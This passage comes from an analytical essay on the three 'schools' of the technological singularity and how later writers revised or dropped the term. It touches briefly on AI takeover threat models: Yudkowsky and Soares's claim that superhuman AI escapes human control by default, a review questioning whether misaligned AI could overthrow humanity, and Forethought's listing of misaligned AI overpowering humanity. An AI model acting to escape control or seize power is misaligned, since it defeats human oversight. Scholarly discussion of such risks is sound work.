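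They disagreed about which regularity to trust. Nobody has measured the underlying difficulty of improving chips, so there is a case for extending the trend in transistor counts, which anyone can check, and ignoring speculation about its causes. Yudkowsky compared his side of the argument to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which a statistical pattern can break down when the behaviour that produced it changes. He thought it absurd that minds running a million times faster than ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The example is persuasive about an extreme case, but it doesn't show how much a modest improvement would speed up progress.

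### How much each improvement leads to

The multiplication factor, k, is a way of asking that question. One improvement triggers k more, those trigger k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total effect is

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain, and with k = 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten. Above 1, the sum has no limit, and the gains keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

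But k does not determine how fast this happens. Yudkowsky's example in 2013 was the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim therefore needs a second premise, about the time between one improvement and the next. Yudkowsky supplied it in 2007 by saying that progress would run at the speed of transistors.

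In the later paper, Yudkowsky distinguished a "fizzle," where k is below 1, from a "combustion," where k is slightly above 1, and an "explosion," where k is well above 1 and delays are short. He thought a k slightly above 1 would produce growth like the world economy's, which is roughly exponential. A combustion could therefore also satisfy the strong claim of Accelerating Change. His 2007 condition, a factor above 1, covers both combustions and explosions, but only an explosion would depart from Kurzweil's curves.

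Hanson argued in 1998 that the feedback would probably be weak, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. People who expected an explosion, he wrote, imagined an engineer making itself one percent smarter again and again, and assumed that the task never got harder. Students learn how to learn, yet the benefits of further schooling eventually fall. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up. Hanson also thought that a single rise in intelligence would cause a single jump in output, and he saw no reason for growth to be faster afterwards.

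Hanson made a similar point about processor speed on the Extropians' list. In reply, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) suggested that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to affect the pace of progress, and that this would change within decades if their capacity kept growing. Hanson answered that even then, growth at the current rate would mean a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

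Yudkowsky answered in 2013 that past growth from agriculture, science and computing came from people who could not use the gains to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy more hardware or rewrite its own algorithms, so he expected its "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to be higher. He also argued that human evolution had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve.

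Yudkowsky replied that this difficulty would have shown up earlier. If chips became so hard to improve that ever-faster researchers could only keep Moore's law steady, researchers with unchanging human brains should have fallen behind it. They did not, and it would be a strange coincidence if the work became much harder just as AIs took it over.

This is a good reply to Kurzweil, but it is less effective against Hanson. Human brains stayed the same, but the effort people put into research grew. Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more research hours and money into successive generations of chips. Chips could have been getting harder to improve all along, with larger teams making up the difference. He had some evidence against this, since computing power grew faster than the cost of research. But he also suspected that in many scientific fields exponentially greater investment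 was producing only constant annual progress, which he attributed partly to social causes. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Large returns would break Kurzweil's curves, while small returns would cause the intelligence explosion to fizzle out.

### The Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion

Yudkowsky wrote that all three strong claims tend to contradict each other, but his 2099 example covers only the conflicts between Accelerating Change and each of the other two. At first sight, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion clearly conflict too, because the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is a forecast of what happens after the first smarter-than-human mind appears, and under the strong Event Horizon claim that period can't be predicted.

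Both could still be true. An explosion might happen without anyone having been able to know that it would. But nobody could have good reason to assert both in advance, because the argument for the Event Horizon would undercut any confidence in the explosion. How serious this is depends on Yudkowsky's Deep Blue argument, which goes as follows:

1. Anyone who could always tell where Deep Blue would move could play at its level, by making the same moves.
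2. So a weaker player cannot always tell where Deep Blue will move.
3. In the same way, people cannot tell what a mind smarter than theirs will do.
4. So the future after such a mind appears is absolutely unpredictable.

The first two steps are sound, with small qualifications. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts them to domains too complicated for perfect play, since an ordinary person can predict the moves of a perfect player at noughts and crosses. A reader's comment below the entry adds that someone with enough paper and time could find Deep Blue's exact moves by doing its calculations by hand. The argument therefore assumes the predictor has limited time and no equivalent computer. Step three extends the result from chess to everything else, which is reasonable for predictions of exact actions.

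Step four doesn't follow, because people can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, if they know the goal and believe that whoever is pursuing it is competent to reach it. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its individual moves, but they had built it to win and could predict that it probably would. Yudkowsky made this objection in two blog posts in 2008, a year after the essay. He wrote that he could not guess the next move of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could be confident of losing to him. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving through a strange city may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can still expect to reach the airport.

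A variation on the chess example shows that this is real knowledge about the opponent. *Vingean uncertainty*, a later entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a player called RandomBlue that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the reader would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in each position. The reader is equally uncertain about each player's moves, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the reader missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The belief about who will win therefore contains information that the beliefs about individual moves do not.

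This is easier in chess than in life, because the goal is public and the rules are fixed. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom argued that goals could make outcomes predictable outside chess too. He reasoned that people would create the superintelligence and could influence its values, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. Someone who knew those values might therefore foresee roughly how events would turn out. Bostrom admitted that it could be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best served a given value, and that the makers might give the machine the wrong values by mistake. If they didn't notice the mistake, a prediction based on their intentions would be wrong.

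Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for, since energy is useful for almost any purpose.

In 1998, Hanson objected to the idea that understanding depends on a simple ranking of minds, in which people are to superhumans as goldfish are to people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can think abstractly, already have sciences of the mind, and in groups understand systems too complicated for any one person. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, with no sharp horizon.

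Finney thought that even insects can predict the few things about people that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humanity. By that analogy, people might predict some simple things about superhumans while missing most of what superhumans think. But insects succeed through instincts that evolved over long contact with larger animals, and people would have no such preparation for the first superhuman mind.

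The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that prediction is a matter of degree. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably consider it very likely. Nielsen also looked for limits that would apply to any mind. A superintelligence almost certainly could not send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that some computing problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. He conceded that such limits were not the most interesting thing to know, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics.

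Together, these objections refute the claim that the future would be "absolutely" unpredictable. They do not refute the narrower claim that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, which Yampolskiy (2019) defends as an impossibility result. This narrower claim is compatible with the Intelligence Explosion, because a person could expect machines to improve themselves rapidly without being able to say what the improvements would be, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose without knowing how.

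### Paths and endpoints

Yudkowsky later made the distinction between exact steps and final outcomes central to his case about AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Resources for Introduction*). Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which they observe that nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, but that the player will almost certainly lose. Nobody can trace every molecule of an ice cube in hot water either, but the cube will melt.

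Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict when events will happen and who will cause them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. They therefore disagree with the strong claims of both other schools. Accelerating Change claims that dates can be predicted, which they consider very difficult, and the Event Horizon claims that the endpoint can't be known, although they think they know it.

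The lottery and ice cube predictions work differently from the chess one, however. Kasparov's victory is predictable because he is trying to win, whereas a lottery player's loss is predictable because nearly every possible draw is a losing one. To apply the lottery reasoning to superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares must first show that nearly every way of building it ends in loss of control. Unlike the prediction that ice will melt, theirs depends on unsettled questions. A December 2025 review in Lawfare found their thesis unproven because of three: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

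The narrower claim about exact actions also creates a difficulty within the Intelligence Explosion. A mind that designs a smarter successor cannot foresee exactly what that successor will do, as Arbital notes, so it has to approve the design on more general grounds. In an explosion, each generation of machines would have to decide in this way whether to trust the next.

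## How later writers used and changed the division

### Three schools or nine meanings

Early in 2009, news of Kurzweil's plans for a Singularity University led to a backlash against singularity talk in general. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, objected that the word "singularity" had lost any useful meaning because it covered three competing schools. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* quotes his post at length. Anissimov felt closer to the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion than to Accelerating Change, because both treat superintelligence as "a discrete technological milestone." He argued that superintelligence would have a huge impact regardless of whether other technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still.

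This was a good use of Yudkowsky's distinction, because evidence that progress in medicine or transport has stalled may refute Kurzweil but not Anissimov. However, he did not address the disagreement between the two schools he preferred, which is about whether anyone can say what a superintelligence would do. In the passages that Futurismic quotes, he himself said that a superintelligence need not have the crude psychology that evolution gave animals, and that long wars between minds of very different speeds were science fiction. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody could know either of these things.

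*What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity*, a February 2009 reply on another blog, reversed Yudkowsky's preferences. The blogger found Accelerating Change the most reasonable school because it matched people's experience of technology, and thought the Intelligence Explosion the "flakier" of the other two. One reason was that pure thought has produced only a small part of science. Einstein could reach relativity largely by thinking, but Darwin needed a great deal of observation and Faraday had to tinker with equipment. This is a better objection to the speed of an intelligence explosion than to its possibility. Under Yudkowsky's strong claim, progress would happen on the timescale of transistors, and experiments on slow physical processes can't keep up with that.

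By 2010 Sandberg had found nine meanings in the literature. The table sets his list beside the schools of the 2007 essay.

| Sandberg's meaning | What it claims | Nearest school in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating Change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Accelerating Change, core claim |
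| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence Explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates a smarter-than-human mind | None alone; two schools start from it |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Event Horizon |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | None; resembles the Event Horizon's "difference-in-kind" |
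| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | None |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | None; Yudkowsky rejected it |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | None |

Sandberg thought these fell into three major groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom's 1998 comment with noticing the groups and cited Yudkowsky's essay only for discussing them. This gives Bostrom slightly too much credit, because his list included superintelligence but no feedback loop.

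Sandberg also pointed out differences that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Writers also disagreed about whether the important thing was a moment, a process or a long historical trend. Sandberg wanted to compare mathematical models, so he then concentrated on the meanings that involve growth in technology or intelligence and mostly left out the prediction horizon.

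Sandberg's list of nine meanings raises an obvious objection to the essay, which is that three schools seem too few. Yudkowsky would probably reply with his own test, that a meaning counts as a school only if it has an argument behind it. That test would exclude infinite progress, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered plausible. It would also exclude the bare emergence of superintelligence, although Sandberg took that meaning from a one-sentence definition on the website of Yudkowsky's own institute.

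It doesn't work against the inflexion point. Sandberg gave two arguments for the inflexion point. The first is that exponential growth needs resources, and even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so its growth must eventually slow. The second is that knowledge might run out, if there are only so many useful facts about nature and the remaining ones become harder to find. The physicist Theodore Modis, whom Sandberg listed as a proponent, has long argued that technological progress levels off after periods of apparent acceleration.

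The phase transition also has an argument behind it, with premises and a conclusion, which is enough to pass Yudkowsky's test. In Sandberg's summary, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen reasoned that competition for scarce resources favours doing more with less, and that better ways of sharing solutions make further improvements spread faster. He expected the result to be a kind of global superorganism. Sandberg found the general idea hard to test, because without a detailed model of the parts nobody can say when such a transition has happened.

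So the essay's list is incomplete by its own standard, and its three schools are better understood as the ones with the most followers in 2007. Modis would be a slightly awkward addition because he argues that a singularity cannot happen, but a reader who wants to judge Kurzweil's forecasts needs Modis's view at least as much as Vinge's.

### The schools as a definition

On the forum LessWrong, the division became a standard way of explaining the word "singularity". The *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned list of questions and answers about "Friendly AI" (AI that is safe and beneficial to people), cited Sandberg for the word's many meanings and Yudkowsky for the three it explained, starting with the intelligence explosion. One reader, who had never come across any others, asked whether there really were significantly more than three. Another thought that many versions were hybrids, and gave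 Kurzweil's as an example.

A third reader pointed out that the draft quoted the phrase "event horizon" from Vinge's 1993 paper, which contains neither that phrase nor any mention of black holes, and wondered where the comparison came from. Vinge had used a black hole as an image in his *Omni* column ten years before the paper, but he was referring to the centre of the hole, not its horizon. "Event Horizon" was Yudkowsky's name for the school, and the draft had wrongly quoted it as the words of Vinge, the school's supposed founder.

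An older version of the LessWrong wiki's entry, visible in its revision history, combined two of the schools by defining the Singularity as the point at which self-improving AI becomes dramatically smarter than humans and the future becomes unpredictable. Editors replaced this with the three schools and added that the forum mostly used the term to mean the intelligence explosion. The newer text is clearer, but it credits Vinge with Yudkowsky's argument that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as the agent. The mistake was easy to make because the essay lists Vinge as the Event Horizon school's only advocate directly below that argument.

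### Keeping the explosion and leaving the word

Other writers wanted to drop the word "singularity" altogether. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about contradictory strong claims as evidence that the term was overloaded, and then rejected each of its senses. He saw nothing "singular" about exponential growth, since mice that find a pile of grain also multiply exponentially. He thought a prediction horizon would keep receding as people approached it and their models improved, so it could never mark a particular event. He thought the intelligence explosion was a reasonable idea, but noted that it already had "a perfectly good name."

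Tyler also thought the explosion had begun. Computers already did much of the work of designing computers, so machines contributed substantially to the familiar doubling of computing speed. This weakens the argument that doubling times will suddenly shrink once AIs do the research, because that argument depends on a contrast between research with no machine help and research done entirely by machines. The argument keeps some force because people still set the pace wherever machines could not do the work alone.

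Academic philosophers kept the word "singularity" but narrowed or rebuilt its meaning. David Chalmers published a long analysis in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. According to LessWrong's summary, he concentrated on the intelligence explosion and defended three premises. The first is that people will create human-level AI, which he supported by pointing to the evolution of human intelligence and the possibility of emulating a brain. The second is that some extendible method will lead from there to greater-than-human AI, and the third generalises that step. He did not use Kurzweil's curves or the claim that the future is unknowable as premises. His practical conclusion was that people should build the right values into the first AIs.

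Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) introduced *Singularity Hypotheses*, a large collection of essays for and against the idea of a singularity. They worried that writers who disagreed about its causes, timescale and even nature might not have a coherent notion of it, and they sent contributors fifteen questions, beginning with what exactly the hypothesis claims. They looked for what all the accounts shared and settled on two features, acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history, which they treated as jointly necessary and sufficient for a singularity.

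This gives the three schools new roles. Accelerating Change supplies half of the definition and the main argument, which extrapolates past trends until they imply a radical transformation. The intelligence explosion, through software, becomes one of two routes to that transformation. The other is a "biointelligence explosion" among enhanced humans. The event horizon remains as part of a black hole metaphor for how radical and hard to foresee the change will be.

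The definition excludes some cases that the schools would count as singularities. In the case Sandberg modelled, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and passes a fixed human level. Nothing accelerates, so this isn't a singularity under the definition, even though it could leave people living alongside minds they cannot understand.

The retreat from the word "singularity" was uneven even within the same volume. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute titled their chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import," and argued that such an explosion was likely and that people could take steps to make it beneficial. But Muehlhauser's other chapter, written with Louie Helm, was called "The Singularity and Machine Ethics."

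The Institute itself changed its name in January 2013. Its stated reason was that Singularity University had bought the annual Singularity Summit the month before, and the Institute had agreed as part of the deal to choose another name to avoid "brand confusion." It chose the very general name Machine Intelligence Research Institute because, according to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

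*The Singularity Wars*, a history posted on LessWrong, traces the intellectual disagreement behind the confusion of brands to two of the three schools, with Yudkowsky favouring the Intelligence Explosion and Kurzweil promoting Accelerating Change. The post also argues that Singularity University mostly taught people about promising new technology, which had little to do even with the transformed world Kurzweil predicted for the 2040s. A commenter objected that helping people contribute to accelerating change was exactly what Kurzweil's meaning called for. The post advises, "Time to stop using the word." The two camps had been close enough that the Institute listed Kurzweil as a board member for several years, although someone who had looked at the minutes said he didn't know it for most of that time.

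Bostrom had hoped in 1998 to settle what "singularity" meant, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he stopped using the word. He complained that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had gathered an aura of techno-utopianism. Since most of its meanings were irrelevant to his argument, he wrote about the intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

Bostrom was just as careful to separate his case from Accelerating Change. He reported Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Bostrom allowed that people persuaded by such growth diagrams might find it hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without much faster and more efficient minds, but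 he said that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises."

Yudkowsky himself wrote on his website that the word "Singularity" had acquired "unsavory connotations" and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's law: "So forget the word." In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for *Scientific American*, the science journalist Horgan asked how Yudkowsky's vision differed from Kurzweil's. Horgan had reason to ask, because an earlier interview, in 2008, had gone badly after he assumed that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. Yudkowsky answered that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word" packed with incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it.

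The rest of his answer is relevant to the essay's claim that the three core claims support each other. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. This is compatible with change being faster now than 500 years ago, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technological change feeds on itself and therefore keeps accelerating. The only threshold he cared about was when AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said that nobody could use a graph to predict when this would happen, and that nobody knew whether it was near or far. By then he was relying on the Intelligence Explosion and hardly at all on Accelerating Change.

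### Testing the schools

*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later LessWrong post, reproduced all six of Yudkowsky's claims and scored them against the progress of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. It added a "no singularity" school, in which growth slows and the world stays recognisable. Accelerating Change and the Event Horizon did best. The Intelligence Explosion did worst of the three, because larger models had crossed thresholds one ability at a time and no single breakthrough had set off a chain of others.

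The post also used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must spend to erase a bit of information, to argue against a rapid explosion. It claimed that an AI could not become vastly more intelligent in days or weeks because it would first have to obtain much more energy. One commenter argued that the limit proves little without many additional doubtful assumptions, and that an explosion lasting a week instead of a day would still be an explosion. Another noted that an AI might improve itself without extra power by finding a more efficient design.

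The scoring also came too early. One commenter observed that no public model could yet improve itself without human researchers. Yudkowsky's strong claim is about what happens once a model can do this, so years of steady progress by human researchers were weak evidence against it. The Event Horizon scored well mainly because of a comparison between humans and chimpanzees that people could have made in 2007.

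In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad chose a narrower target. He borrowed a three-part definition from Eden and colleagues, in which a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In his version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Its growth must continue until the agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and the discontinuity is that human destiny then rests with them.

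This is very close to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. It leaves out the Event Horizon, because Thorstad's discontinuity concerns who controls the future and doesn't require that the future be unpredictable. He also set aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he found contentious but worth serious consideration, so his argument doesn't address most of Accelerating Change either. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, defines the singularity as a future event in which machines rapidly become significantly smarter than humans, and in this area of philosophy the word now refers to only one of the schools.

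Thorstad showed how demanding that target is. Intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and it would take twenty years even if it doubled every two. Most models of an explosion therefore assume growth that approaches infinity at a finite date. He objected that good ideas become harder to find. His most relevant evidence is an economic study of the semiconductor industry, which found that a given amount of research produced only an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971. Moore's law had continued because companies spent far more money and labour on it.

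The figure supports Hanson's suspicion that chips were getting harder to improve all along. It is a reason to be less confident in an explosion, but it doesn't settle the question, because Thorstad's argument concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves. If AIs do the research, the amount may grow very quickly, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty. His argument also doesn't affect the core claim, which would hold even if the feedback were weak.

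### The word returns

Some recent work still uses Good's phrase. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, treats the explosion as a period with enormous benefits, such as much longer healthy lives, and a series of "grand challenges." For example, misaligned AI might overpower humanity, or whoever controls superintelligence might seize power. Preparing for specific problems assumes that people can foresee at least the kinds of trouble that superhuman minds would bring, which the strong Event Horizon claim denies.

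Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, returned to the older word "singularity" in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Event horizon" suggests Vinge's school, while "takeoff" is a common name for the rapid rise of AI that Good's school predicts. The title suggests something more gradual than either. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, read the essay as describing an almost imperceptible arrival, in which AI overtakes people in many ways while most of them carry on much as before. Such gradual change is closest to Accelerating Change, though it doesn't by itself imply a curve that anyone could use to predict when inventions will arrive.

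Altman used "event horizon" differently from Yudkowsky. In his second sentence he wrote that the approach to superintelligence had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be," whereas the essay's Event Horizon predicts a future weirder than most science fiction. His phrase makes more sense as a point of no return, the other property of a black hole's horizon that Eden and colleagues had mentioned. A commenter on the Friendly AI draft had explained that physicists can predict what happens to something crossing the horizon, and that physics breaks down only near the centre. Altman's usage fits that physics better than the name of Vinge's school does.

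Fortune (2025) described Altman's event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself," which makes it the start of an intelligence explosion. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Altman's reassurance rather than his terms. He headed his comments on the opening lines "Prepare For High Weirdness" and argued that, by default, things would clearly not be fine. Mowshowitz's dispute with Altman is partly about timing, since the world could become strange or dangerous after superintelligence arrives even if the approach to it is uneventful.

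In July 2026, comments by Altman and Elon Musk brought the word "singularity" back into the news. Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence. Fortune (2026) explained the term using Kurzweil's 2005 book and the dates he gave in it.
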